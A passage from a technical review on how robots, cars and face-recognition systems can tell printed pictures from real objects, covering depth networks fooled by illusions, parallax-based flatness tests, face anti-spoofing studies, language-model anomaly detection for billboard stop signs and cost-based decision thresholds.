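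The system starts from the scaled monocular estimate and corrects it 32 times, each time using both sets of scores near the current disparity. The network has no fixed rule for choosing between them and learned how to use them from artificial stereo images. Ordinary matching nearly always works in these images, so the network could have learned to ignore the monocular scores. To prevent this, the researchers damaged one set of scores in random parts of each image by shifting matches, inserting false ones or adding noise. The network then had to rely on the other set in those places.

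Another rule is meant for mirrors, where stereo measures the reflected room behind the glass. If the monocular estimate is nearer and seems reliable, the system lowers the scores of more distant matches. A printed picture of a mug might trigger this rule, because the monocular estimate puts the mug's front nearer than the paper. The effect would probably be small, since the rule reduces a score by at most 10%. The MonoTrap illusions the paper describes mostly suggest depth behind the surface, so they are not a good test of a picture that seems to stick out.

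### Training a network to keep pictures flat

Nguyen and colleagues tested monocular networks on 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements, including pavement pictures like the ones that PHANTOM simulated for cars. They also cropped each photograph around the illusion. Their score measures how sharply the estimated depth bends inside the picture. For three neighbouring pixels, the bend is

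$$\left|z_1 - 2z_2 + z_3\right|$$

which is zero if the depth changes steadily. Edited images without an illusion scored about 54. The best of the standard networks, the small version of the original Depth Anything, scored 460. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995, twice as high as its predecessor's 495, so newer networks do not necessarily do better.

The score does not measure how deep the false relief was, because the researchers rescaled the depths inside each picture to a standard range before scoring. On a wall facing the camera, a false bulge of 1 mm could therefore get the same score as one of 10 cm.

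In one street scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated a patterned piece of road as flat when given the whole image, but produced false obstacles when given only the patterned part. This is a problem for a robot with a camera on its wrist. At 30 cm, an A4 print almost fills the example camera's image, so as the hand approaches, the camera loses sight of the surroundings that could reveal that the object is a print.

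The researchers then trained a small addition to Depth Anything V2, with about 4 million parameters, on 421 of the scenes. The training penalised bends inside the illusions and changes elsewhere. On the other 47 scenes, the score fell from 995 to 59. On the real scenes recorded by Yao and colleagues, the average error fell from 5.8 pixels to 1.75, nearly as low as for stereo. However, the researchers obtained the 1.75 figure by fitting the scale and offset to the measured depth.

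That is a large improvement, and it suggests that ordinary networks miss much of the evidence in imperfect pictures. It does not solve the problem of identical images. A network trained this way might also flatten real objects. Its general accuracy fell only slightly. It correctly identified the nearer of two points 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a version trained without the penalty on bends. However, the researchers did not test it on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, the objects most dangerous to mistake for paint.

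No one seems to have published a test of how *Depth Anything 3* (2025), which accepts any number of views, or any depth network released in 2026 handles flat pictures. In their September 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues list sky, object edges, and transparent or reflective surfaces as the regions where networks persistently fail, but they do not include pictures.

### A robot with estimated 3D input

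A program can turn an estimated depth map into a point cloud with the same formulas it would use for a measured one. Developers use such estimates for navigation and grasping. In driving, they convert the estimates to point clouds called "pseudo-LiDAR" and pass these to detectors designed for real LiDAR.

With a point cloud of this kind, a flatness test would miss a good print. If the network gives the print the relief of a real mug, the plane fit leaves a typical residual of 8.9 mm, and the robot treats the mug as real. Requiring the recogniser and the depth estimate to agree does not help, because both depend on the same pixels. If a print deceives each of them 90% of the time, it would pass both 81% of the time if their errors were independent, but the errors could coincide, and then it would pass 90% of the time.

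Some systems mix measured and estimated depth. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use a monocular network to fill the gaps between LiDAR points or to guide stereo matching on plain surfaces. The flatness test should still use only the measured values. A developer who does not know how a camera produces its depth map can quickly test it by holding a full-size print of a mug upright in front of the camera. A mug-shaped bulge in the map means at least part of the depth comes from the mug's appearance.

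## Moving the camera

A robot with one ordinary camera can measure an object's relief by taking a second image from another position. When a camera moves sideways, near points shift further across the image than far ones. This parallax appears between the front of a real mug and its outline, but not on a flat print. Researchers have also tried to use parallax to detect photographs of faces, with mixed success, partly because their cameras usually stood still and the user had to move instead.

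### A step to the side

If the camera moves sideways by $b$ without turning, a point at distance $Z$ shifts by $fb/Z$ pixels, as it would between the two lenses of a stereo camera. If the nearest point of an object stands $r$ in front of its outline, that point shifts further than the outline by

$$\Delta = fb\left(\frac{1}{Z-r} - \frac{1}{Z}\right) = \frac{f\,b\,r}{Z(Z-r)}$$

Moving the camera 5 cm sideways has the same effect as the 5 cm stereo baseline. The front of the mug at 60 cm shifts 3.8 pixels more than its outline, while all parts of an upright print at that distance shift equally.

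A moving camera can take a longer step when the object is further away, whereas a stereo camera's lenses are a fixed distance apart. At 5 metres, a 50 cm step leaves a difference of about 0.5 pixels for the mug, ten times as much as a 5 cm step. But the scene has to stay still between the two images.

The direction of the step also matters. If the camera moves from 60 cm to 40 cm away, the edge of the mug's logo, 1 cm from the centre line, appears 0.6 pixels from where it would be on a print. Moving 20 cm sideways instead produces a difference of 15 pixels at the front of the mug. A camera on a robot's wrist that travels straight towards its target therefore collects little evidence of whether the target is a print until it is close.

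### How a flat surface maps from one view to another

Different parts of a flat print can also shift by different amounts, for example if the paper is tilted or the camera turns as it moves. The test therefore needs a rule that holds for any flat surface and any movement, such as the homography, which is a single mapping between two views of a plane.

Let $n$ be a vector of length one perpendicular to the paper, and $d$ the distance from the first camera position to the paper's plane. Every point $X$ on the paper, measured from that camera position, satisfies $n^{\mathsf T}X = d$. After the move, the same point has the position $X' = RX + t$ relative to the camera, where the matrix $R$ describes the rotation and the vector $t$ the translation. On the paper $n^{\mathsf T}X/d$ equals 1, so multiplying $t$ by it changes nothing:

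$$X' = RX + t\,\frac{n^{\mathsf T}X}{d} = \left(R + \frac{t\,n^{\mathsf T}}{d}\right)X$$

The camera matrix $K$ turns positions into pixels. For the example camera, with pixels counted from the centre of the image, it has 640, 640 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a position by $K$ and dividing by the last of the three resulting numbers gives the pinhole formula. The pixel $x$ in the first image therefore maps to the pixel $x'$ in the second by

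$$x' \sim Hx, \qquad H = K\left(R + \frac{t\,n^{\mathsf T}}{d}\right)K^{-1}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ have a 1 added as a third number, and $\sim$ means "equal after dividing by the last number".

For a 5 cm step to the right in front of an upright print, $R$ leaves everything unchanged, $t$ is $(-5, 0, 0)$, $n$ is $(0, 0, 1)$ and $d$ is 60. The formula then gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -53.3 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

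which moves every point 53.3 pixels to the left. A tilted print or a turning camera changes the numbers in $H$, but one matrix still works for the whole sheet. The front of a real mug does not satisfy $n^{\mathsf T}X = d$ for the plane of its outline, so it lands 3.8 pixels from the place that $H$ predicts.

### The flatness test

The robot does not need to know the paper's tilt or distance in advance, because it can estimate $H$ from the images:

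1. Find small patches on the object that have detail in two directions, such as the corners of letters, and follow them through the images taken during the step.
2. Pick four of these points at random and calculate the $H$ that maps them exactly. Count how many other points it maps to within, say, half a pixel of their true positions. Repeat this a few hundred times, keep the $H$ with the highest count and refine it using all the points that agree with it.
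3. Use this $H$ to predict where every point should be in the last image, and measure how far each one is from its prediction.
4. Compare the typical distance with the tracking error. The robot can estimate this error by tracking the points back to the first image and checking how far they land from where they started.

Four points are enough to calculate $H$ because it has eight free numbers and each point gives two equations. The random picks in step 2 prevent a few badly tracked points from spoiling the fit. However, standard software often discards all points that do not fit $H$, and on a mug those are the points that show the surface is not flat. For this test, the robot should discard only points that fail to return to their starting place.

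The fit also absorbs part of the relief. The best $H$ fits a plane somewhere between the mug's outline and its front, and its eight free numbers can even match some of the mug's curve. For a mug as tall as it is wide, with points spread evenly over it, an ordinary fit to all the points reduces the largest difference of 3.8 pixels to a root mean square residual of about 0.64 pixels. An arm that measures its own movement at its joints can fix $R$ and $t$ and fit only the plane's tilt and distance, which leaves a residual of 0.85 pixels.

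| Distance | Sideways step | Extra shift of mug's front | Typical residual after fitting $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 5 cm | 3.8 pixels | 0.64 pixels |
| 1 m | 5 cm | 1.3 pixels | 0.22 pixels |
| 5 m | 5 cm | 0.05 pixels | 0.01 pixels |
| 5 m | 50 cm | 0.5 pixels | 0.09 pixels |

With a tracking error of 0.1 pixels, the test is easy at 60 cm and possible at 1 metre. At 5 metres, the residual is no larger than the tracking error, even after a 50 cm step. The mug is also only 10 pixels wide at that distance, so the robot has few points to track. It would do better to drive closer first.

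The formula for $H$ also assumes a lens that keeps straight lines straight. Many wide-angle lenses bend them, which can make a flat sheet look curved, so the software has to correct the images before the test.

### When the test cannot decide

If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and $H$ becomes $KRK^{-1}$. This formula doesn't include the tilt or distance of a surface, so near and far points all follow the same mapping, and a real mug fits it as well as a flat photograph does. A camera that swivels on a fixed mount comes close to this case, because its lens shifts only slightly as it turns. A program should report "unknown" when the camera has only turned, or has moved too little to reveal the differences in depth it is looking for.

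An object with little texture causes a similar problem. A plain white mug may have only a few trackable points around its rim and handle. With four points, some $H$ fits perfectly whatever the object's shape, so the test needs many more than four.

The test also fails if the object moves by itself, because it depends on the relative movement of camera and object. A mug on a conveyor belt that travels alongside the camera at the same speed shows no parallax. A printed sheet fluttering in a draught appears to have relief, because no single $H$ fits a surface that changes shape. The robot can check for both problems by briefly holding the camera still and seeing whether the tracked points keep moving.

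### Optical flow and the shape of a head

Face recognition usually uses a fixed camera, so any parallax has to come from the user's head moving. Kollreider, Fronthaler and Bigun proposed a test that needs only two or three images. The nose is nearer to the camera than the ears, so when a live head moves, the centre of the face shifts further in the image than the ears do. In a photograph, both shift by about the same amount. They measured these shifts with optical flow, which GhostBusters also uses. Bao and others used optical flow more generally, to look for the ways a flat object can shift and turn.

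Both methods did well on their inventors' own videos. Kollreider and colleagues had an error of about 1.5%, using a threshold chosen afterwards, and Bao and others classified 90% correctly. In *Motion-Based Counter-Measures to Photo Attacks in Face Recognition* (2013), Anjos, Chakka and Marcel rebuilt both methods and got much worse results on a new public collection.

The collection contains videos of 50 people, recorded by a laptop camera at 320 by 240 pixels. The attacks use photographs printed on A4 paper or displayed on a phone or tablet. Somebody holds the photograph by hand in half of the attacks, and it rests on a stand in the other half. The average of the two error rates was 39.4% for the first method and 39.8% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The second method reached 39.8% only after Anjos and colleagues reversed its verdicts. On photographs that rested on a stand,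 the first method did no better than chance, and the second had an error rate above 75%.

One reason may be that the difference between the nose's and ears' movement from one frame to the next is too small to measure reliably. With the example camera's field of view, a 320-pixel image has a focal length of 320 pixels. If a head moves 1 cm sideways with the nose 50 cm away and the ears 60 cm away, the nose shifts about 1.1 pixels further than the ears. But Anjos and colleagues compared consecutive frames, 25 times a second, so if the movement takes a second, the difference between two frames is only 0.04 pixels. A person looking quietly at a laptop may move even less. The rebuilt version of the first method also used approximate ear positions and a different optical flow program, so the original might have done somewhat better.

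Anjos and colleagues' own method was far more accurate, with an average error of 1.52%, but it does not measure flatness. It checks whether the face and its background move in the same directions:

$$\chi^2(F,B) = \sum_i \frac{(F_i - B_i)^2}{F_i + B_i}$$

$F_i$ is the share of the face's pixels that move in direction $i$, and $B_i$ is the same share for the background. Dividing directions into two groups worked best. If 90% of the face moves left while the background is split evenly between left and right, the result is 0.38. If 90% of both move in the same direction, it is zero. The program averages this over 220 frames, or about nine seconds, and treats a low value as a sign of a photograph.

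The method worked because the photographs filled the camera's view, so the face and the background were on the same sheet. When the program could examine only a strip five pixels wide around the face, the error rose to 16%. A photograph of a face cut out along its outline would probably defeat the method, because the real room behind it would not move with the face. The method would also be useless for a robot with a moving camera, because a real mug and the table under it would shift in the same direction and look like a photograph.

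### Rebuilding the shape from a video

Structure from motion combines many images from a moving camera to calculate the camera's path and the three-dimensional positions of the tracked points. *Face liveness detection using 3D structure recovered from a single camera* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) does this for a small set of facial landmarks and uses the resulting shape to decide whether a face is real. Kolagunda's 2019 patent application, *Method and System for Facial Recognition*, describes a liveness check that calculates a homography from such landmarks.

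In 2018, Nguyen, Zitzmann and colleagues, in *Face Spoofing Detection for Smartphones using a 3D Reconstruction*, solved the problem of the motionless user by asking the user to move the phone around the face, either up and down or from side to side. Their program builds a point cloud from the video and finds the three perpendicular directions in which the points spread most, second most and least. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the variances in these directions, the relative thickness is

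$$d_3 = \frac{v_3}{v_1 + v_2 + v_3}$$

This would be about 7% for the visible side of a mug 8 cm wide and 8 cm tall, and zero for a perfect reconstruction of a flat print. The calculation is almost the same as fitting a plane to depth measurements, because $v_3$ is the mean squared distance from the best plane. The division matters because the scene's true size can't be determined from the images alone. A small mug filmed with a short step produces the same images as a large one filmed with a long step. The length of a robot arm's step is known, so the robot can calculate the relief in centimetres.

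A video of a turning head on a screen can produce a convincing three-dimensional shape, so the relative thickness does not expose it. The program therefore also compares the camera path calculated from the images with the phone's motion sensor readings. If the phone hardly moved but the calculated path goes around a head, the face is probably a recording. A robot could make the same comparison using its joint angles, which are usually more accurate than a phone's sensor readings.

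The experiment was small, with 99 genuine logins, 63 video replays and 39 photo attacks by only three people. Nguyen and colleagues published a curve of the trade-off between the two kinds of error but no single error rate. The method did much better than an older one that examined the texture of single images. It was too slow for immediate use on the phones of the time, and the researchers recommended sending the video to a server.

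### Depth from a few frames

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Spatial Gradient and Temporal Depth Learning for Face Anti-spoofing*, trained a network to use motion and surface traces together. They started from three points on a moving face. The nearest is at distance $z$ and the others are $d_1$ and $d_2$ further away. If the points shift by $\Delta u_l$, $\Delta u_m$ and $\Delta u_r$ in the image, then

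$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} = \frac{\Delta u_l/\Delta u_m - 1}{\Delta u_l/\Delta u_r - 1}$$

This ratio can be calculated without knowing the camera's focal length, its distance from the object or how far it moved. If three points on the mug are 56, 58 and 60 cm from the camera, a 5 cm step shifts them by 57.1, 55.2 and 53.3 pixels. The formula gives 0.5, which is correct because the second point is 2 cm farther away than the first and the third is 4 cm farther. On a print parallel to the image plane, all three points shift equally, so the relative depths $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both zero, which shows that the print is flat.

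A video on a screen is harder to detect. Let $\Delta x$ be the movement of the head when somebody filmed it, $z_a$ its distance from the recording camera and $f_a$ that camera's focal length. If the screen itself moves by $\Delta v$ during the attack, the estimated ratio becomes

$$\frac{d_1'}{d_2'} = \frac{d_1}{d_2}\left(1 + \frac{(d_2 - d_1)\,\Delta v}{(z_a + d_1)\,\Delta v + f_a\,\Delta x}\right)$$

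If the screen stays still and parallel to the camera's image, $\Delta v$ is zero and the ratio exactly equals that of the real face. Wang and colleagues call this a "perfect spoofing scene" if the images also lack visible traces of the screen. The usual motion evidence is then missing, because the screen shows a recording of a real head moving. A print cannot create this scene, because the points of a printed picture do not move relative to one another as points on a turning head do.

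The researchers consider a perfect spoofing scene costly and almost impossible to achieve. They are probably right about hiding all traces of the screen from a nearby phone camera, but keeping the screen still is easy with a stand like those Anjos and colleagues used. Even a slightly shaky screen would reveal little. Suppose the nose is 50 cm from the recording camera, the other two points are 5 and 10 cm further back, and the nose appears life-size on the screen. If the head moves 1 cm and the screen wobbles by 2 mm in the same direction, the ratio rises only from 0.500 to 0.508.

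A camera that moves by itself is much harder to fool. When it moves sideways, a stationary screen shifts in its view as one flat surface. To keep up the illusion, the recording would have to change in response to the camera's movement, as in the displays that Suomalainen and colleagues describe. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) names a related problem in face recognition, where deepfakes are a general difficulty for tests that ask the user to move.

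Wang and colleagues' network takes five frames, spaced three frames apart, and outputs a depth map. It was trained to output zero everywhere for fakes and, for genuine faces, to match a map from a program that estimates a face's shape. On the hardest OULU-NPU test, its average error was 5.0%, compared with 5.6% for Jourabloo and colleagues' noise model. The improvement was larger when the methods were trained on one collection and tested on another. With training on CASIA-FASD and testing on Replay-Attack, the network's error was 17.0%, compared with 28.5% for the noise model. In the other direction, the errors were 22.8% and 41.1%. Two older methods that relied on motion had errors close to 50% in both directions.

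Motion may have contributed little to this success. In a test with unfamiliar phones, the researchers added the parts of the network one at a time. Improving how the network processed single frames reduced the error from 6.3% to 3.2%. Adding the parts that compare frames reduced it to about 2.9%, a small gain compared with the variation between phones. In a check with one phone left out of training, the errors were 3.3%, 2.9%, 4.2% and 2.9% for frames one, three, five and seven apart. Parallax usually grows with the time between frames, so a network that depended on it should have improved steadily as the gap increased. Since all fakes had the same correct answer, zero, the network could do well by learning surface traces instead.

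The researchers also built a dataset of 300 people with measured depth, and tested the network on a type of paper and a type of screen that did not appear in training. The error was 6.3% when the network was trained to predict estimated face shapes and 4.6% when it was trained to predict measured ones. After training, the network still received only ordinary images.

### Looking again before reaching

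A robot can move its camera specifically to run the flatness test, an approach researchers call active perception. After detecting a mug, it moves its wrist camera about 5 cm across the line of sight, turning the camera if necessary to keep the mug in view. At 20 cm a second, this first step takes a quarter of a second. If the residual is clearly larger than the tracking error, the robot continues. If it isn't, the robot calculates the residual a real mug would have produced. If that would have been clearly larger than the tracking error, the robot classes the object as flat. Otherwise it takes a longer step or moves closer.

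GP3 obtained similar evidence from three cameras at once, and GhostBusters' depth network got it from the car's movement. A policy trained only to imitate people is unlikely to learn to move the camera before reaching, because a person who knows a mug is real reaches straight for it. A developer would have to add this step as a separate program or demonstrate it in the training recordings.

Touch can provide the same measurement without light. A fingertip moving towards the front of the mug meets it 56 cm from the camera, but next to the outline it travels almost 4 cm further. On an upright print, it meets the paper at the same distance both times. Two touches are enough if the robot knows how the object is tilted. Otherwise, it needs three to define a plane and a fourth to test it. Touch would also work on glass and polished steel, which optical sensors often fail to measure. But a finger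 can knock over a real glass, and the robot gets no measurement until the arm has made most of the reach. Touch therefore suits doubtful cases that a second look has not settled, and only at low speed and force.

A robot can also push something and see what moved. In *SCOD*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2021) had a simulated robot carry out the same 20 short arm movements in two different orders from the same starting position, and compared the final images. If the arm meets nothing, the images match. If a wall blocks the arm, it ends up in a different place, so the whole view differs. If the arm pushes a loose object, the images differ only where the object was and where it is now.

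A network trained on 40,000 artificial image pairs marked those differences. Its marks overlapped the true outlines of moved objects by 97% in familiar rooms and 84% with unfamiliar rooms and objects, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The network also recognised immovable obstacles in 90% of cases and free space in 96%. A printed mug on a wall would presumably count as immovable, and a loose sheet of paper would produce a mark in the shape of the sheet.

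Caselles-Dupré and colleagues measured how well the robot found household objects, but didn't test whether it could recognise a print. The face experiments used prints but no robots, so neither shows how often a robot would avoid reaching for a picture if it looked again or touched the object. The simulator also reset the room between the two sequences, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to put the mug back itself before trying the other order.

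## Shaped prints, flat real objects and the decision to act

A robot can measure depth or move its camera to tell whether a surface is flat, but it needs to know whether the object is real. *Specular- and Diffuse-reflection-based Face Spoofing Detection for Mobile Devices* (2019) says that several methods detect flatness as a surrogate for a fake. A robot that relies on flatness may mistake a bent photograph for a real object, because the photograph has relief, and a real envelope for a fake, because the envelope has almost none.

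### Prints with relief

Face recognition researchers have recorded many fakes that are not flat. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* lists warped photographs, which gain some depth from bending. *CASIA-SURF* (2019) contains colour, depth and infrared recordings of six kinds of attack, which use flat or curved prints with different parts of the face cut out.

If an 8 cm wide print of a mug has accidentally curled by 1 cm in the middle, fitting a plane to it leaves a typical residual of about 3 mm. That is more than the 1.1 mm of noise in the stereo example, so a robot that checks only for flatness would treat the print as a shaped object. A robot that also compares the residual with the 8.9 mm expected of a real mug would still have reason to suspect a print.

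*Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) shows how much detection can fall when a fake has relief. For a dataset called WMCA, the researchers recorded real people and seven kinds of fake from about 40 cm away, in colour, depth, near infrared and thermal infrared. They then tested three programs on each kind of fake after training them without it. Two programs scored each channel separately and averaged the scores. The third, a neural network, combined all four channels. The table gives the share of fakes accepted as genuine (APCER) at thresholds meant to reject 1% of genuine faces.

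| Fake left out of training | IQM-LBP, averaged | RDWT-Haralick, averaged | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prints | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Paper masks | 31.5% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Rigid masks | 27.5% | 15.3% | 0.6% |
| Flexible masks | 56.4% | 28.1% | 5.0% |
| Glasses, some with fake eyes | 100% | 97.1% | 84.3% |

The paper masks came from the same two printers as the flat prints, so their shape is the most likely reason the averaging programs missed more of them. The neural network missed none, but it had trained on rigid and flexible masks. The researchers suggest that training on sophisticated fakes makes simpler, unfamiliar ones easier to detect.

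A test of flatness alone would do badly on this collection because about 59% of its fakes are neither prints nor screens. When the programs used only depth and had trained on every kind of fake, IQM-LBP missed 65% of the fakes, RDWT-Haralick 43% and the neural network 12%. The network must have learned about other aspects of the fakes' shape besides flatness.

Three-dimensional shape matters less to a program that examines the surface, because a paper mask is still paper. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019) tested a network on individual colour images of 13 kinds of fake, again leaving one kind out of training each time. At the threshold where the network accepted fakes and rejected real faces at equal rates, the error was 2.1% for flat prints, 5.7% for paper masks and 26.5% for transparent masks. With one threshold fixed in advance, the average of the two error rates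 was lower for paper masks than for prints, at 4.5% against 6.0%. But the prints were unusually hard to detect, because the researchers had recorded them only when they fooled an earlier program.

They also tested bent and cut photographs from CASIA-FASD. When a genuine face was compared with a fake, both picked at random, the network gave the genuine one the better score about 97% of the time, whether the fake was bent or cut. The figures for flat prints in two other collections were 99.6% and 81.6%, so bending made less difference than the choice of collection.

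Nobody seems to have published similar figures for the shaped pictures a household robot would encounter, such as those on packaging. A picture of an apple on a round tin 8 cm wide has the same relief as the body of the mug, so a flatness test would not detect that the apple is printed. A picture on the side of a box is flat, but if the detector's outline includes the whole box, the depth measurements will be those of a solid object.

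A cardboard figure of a person is also flat, but a car may be too far away to measure its flatness. For the example stereo camera, a disparity error of 0.1 pixels at 20 metres corresponds to a depth error of 1.25 metres, several times the thickness of a person. A wider baseline would reduce this error, but the car might still have to decide before the measurement is good enough.

Other fakes, such as a plastic apple, have exactly the right shape and would pass any test that checks whether an object is flat. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, also often struggle to tell real objects from look-alikes. A solid shape can also make deliberately misleading patterns more reliable. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that patterned solid objects misled a robot with a wrist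 camera from angles at which flat patterns lost much of their effect.

### Flat things that a robot should pick up

Envelopes, cards, magazines and towels are flat but real, and people will expect household robots to handle them. *FlatLab* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for handling such objects, with 104 flat objects in 21 categories. If 50 of the 500 objects a robot is asked to handle in a day are flat, and it treats flatness as proof that an object is only a picture, it will refuse all 50.

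Their system receives an object's point cloud without colours and picks one of three ways to lift it. It slides small, thin objects to the edge of the table, lifts large, thick ones with two arms, and squeezes soft ones into a fold that the gripper can hold. Flatness helps the robot decide how to grasp an object, but it is poor evidence about whether to grasp it. For example, a photograph of a mug is a flat object that the robot should pick up if somebody asks for the photograph, but not if they ask for the mug.

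In simulation, the system picked up 69% of objects from categories that were not in its training data, compared with 25% for the VLA π0.5 and 18% for OpenVLA. On a real two-armed robot, the new system succeeded about 80% of the time across more than 30 objects.

These figures also make repeated failure to grasp an object weaker evidence that it is a picture. For DexGraspVLA, three failures in a row raised the odds of a picture about 32-fold. If a policy fails 75% of the time on unfamiliar flat objects, and its attempts are independent, it will fail three times in a row on 42% of them, so three failures raise the odds only 2.4-fold.

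The plane-fit test avoids many false alarms if it uses an expected relief for each kind of object. But it then cannot distinguish a real envelope from a printed photograph of one, because both are flat.

### A road sign and its surroundings

A real stop sign is a flat plate with a printed design, so neither its shape nor its surface reliably distinguishes it from a picture of a stop sign. A driver needs to know whether somebody put the sign there to control traffic on this road. GhostBusters used one of its four networks to examine a sign's surroundings for this reason.

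Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tried to judge context with a language model. They call a stop sign on a billboard a semantic anomaly, meaning a misleading combination of familiar things. In drives simulated with CARLA, an object detector described the camera's view twice a second, with phrases such as "near the road". The language model checked each description for anything that might confuse the car.

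The model flagged 15 of 16 billboard signs. On routes with ordinary stop signs, it raised a false alarm on 9% of the images, or about one every five or six seconds. With ordinary traffic lights, the false alarm rate was 46%.

The researchers counted a billboard as caught if the model raised at least one alarm while it was in view, which makes the result look better than scoring each image separately would. On the same routes, the model raised false alarms on 14% of images with no billboard visible. At that rate, ten images would produce at least one alarm 78% of the time by chance, if the errors were independent. Chance probably doesn't explain most of the result, though, because an older method that measures the object detector's uncertainty raised false alarms on 11% of the images but caught only 2 of the 16 billboards.

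Most of the errors came from the object detector. In one scene it described a real stop sign as "image of a stop sign on a billboard", which could lead a car to drive through a junction without stopping. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model identified all 16 billboards, and its false-alarm rate for ordinary stop signs fell from 9% to 3%.

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of simulated scenes but scored each image separately. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o flagged 12% of the images with a billboard sign and 3% of the ordinary ones. The researchers' best method flagged 17% and 11%, so an alarm from it is very weak evidence that a sign is only a picture.

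Their method compares the numbers that describe each object with those stored from ordinary drives, and raises an alarm if it finds no close match. This can detect an elephant on the road. But ordinary drives contain both stop signs and billboards, so neither is unusual when examined separately. Ronecker and colleagues suggest also representing the relations between objects, which would let the method detect the unusual combination of the two.

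### Why most alarms are about real objects

If 1 in 10,000 of a robot's detections is a print, a million detections include 100 prints and 999,900 real objects. A check that misclassifies 1% of prints and 1% of real objects would catch 99 of the prints but also flag 9,999 real objects, so about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prints among the detections, the probability that an alarm concerns a print is

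$$P(\text{print} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{APCER})}{\pi\,(1-\text{APCER}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{BPCER}}$$

Because prints are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the BPCER. In this example, reducing the APCER from 1% to zero would catch one more print, while reducing the BPCER from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms. The share also depends on how common prints are in a given place. In a shop full of posters, where 1 detection in 10 might be a picture, about 92% of the same check's alarms would be correct.

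More checks can help. If each check makes its errors independently, one can multiply the odds of a print by a factor for every check that raises an alarm:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_i \frac{1-\text{APCER}_i}{\text{BPCER}_i}$$

For a check with 1% errors, the factor is 99. The table shows the results for the million detections if the robot requires one, two or three such alarms.

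| Independent alarms required | Prints flagged | Real objects flagged | Real share of flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 51% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 1% |

### When cues fail together

The improvement in the table depends entirely on the two tests making independent errors. Suppose half of the 9,999 real objects flagged by a depth sensor are envelopes and other flat things. If the robot then moves its camera sideways and tests for flatness again, it will flag all of these again, along with 1% of the rest. That leaves 98 prints and about 5,050 real objects, so 98% of the flagged objects are still real. Repeating the test corrects measurement errors, but it still treats flat things as pictures. Checking the surface may not help either, since an envelope is also made of paper.

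The WMCA results show the same problem with fakes. When the network used one channel at a time, it missed 66% of the fakes in grey-scale images, 12% in depth, 5% in near infrared and 3% in thermal infrared. If those failures had been independent, about 0.01% of the fakes would have passed all four. When the network combined the four channels, it missed 0.6%, and every fake it missed was a pair of glasses. Glasses cover only a small part of a living face, so the rest looks genuine in every channel, and many genuine users wear glasses too.

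The comparison is rough because the combined network had its own threshold, but the network still did far better than any single channel. The method of combining the channels also mattered, since averaging the older programs' scores left 6% and 14% of the fakes undetected.

Checks that look for different kinds of error are more useful together. Elhafsi and colleagues' language model detected 92% of all the simulated anomalies, compared with 30% for the method that measures uncertainty. But the language model detected 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while the uncertainty method detected 80%, and both raised false alarms more than 40% of the time in that task. A developer could use the language model to check whether a scene makes sense and the uncertainty method to check whether the detector has identified the objects in it correctly.

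### Deciding from probabilities and costs

Even a well-calibrated probability does not tell a machine what to do. That also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian ahead is real, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the cost of failing to brake for a real person, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of braking for a picture. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{hit}}$ and braking has an expected extra cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. Braking is therefore better when

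$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. With the numbers in the table, three independent alarms still leave a 1% chance that the person is real, so the car should brake. A fourth alarm would bring the probability below the limit. A Tesla that slows for a projected pedestrian may therefore be following a sensible rule, even though this looks foolish to someone who knows about the projector.

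The limit rises when braking is dangerous. If a lorry is close behind and a sudden stop is one fiftieth as bad as hitting a person, the limit is about 2%, and three alarms would be enough to rule out an emergency stop. The car can also slow gently while it collects more evidence. At 50 km/h it needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so if a doubtful figure is 40 metres ahead, it has roughly two seconds to do this before it has to brake hard.

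A robot arm usually has more time. It can reach, ignore the object or look again. Let $W$ be the cost of reaching for a picture, $M$ the cost of ignoring a real object and $L$ the cost of another look. If that look settles the matter, it is the best choice when

$$\frac{L}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{L}{W}$$

Suppose another look takes 1 second, a wasted reach takes 10 seconds and ignoring a real mug delays its owner by a minute. The arm should then look again if $p$ is between 1.7% and 90%. After a single alarm from the check in the example, $p$ is still 99%, so the expected waste from reaching is only a tenth of a second, and the arm should reach for the mug.

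If a mistaken reach could knock over something fragile, it might be as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, which raises the upper limit to 99.9%. Without an alarm, $p$ is 99.99% and the arm can reach at once, but after an alarm it should look again. The check is therefore useful mainly where a wrong movement could do real damage. The second look should provide a different kind of evidence from the first, for the reason illustrated by the envelopes.

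### Doubt as a reason to check

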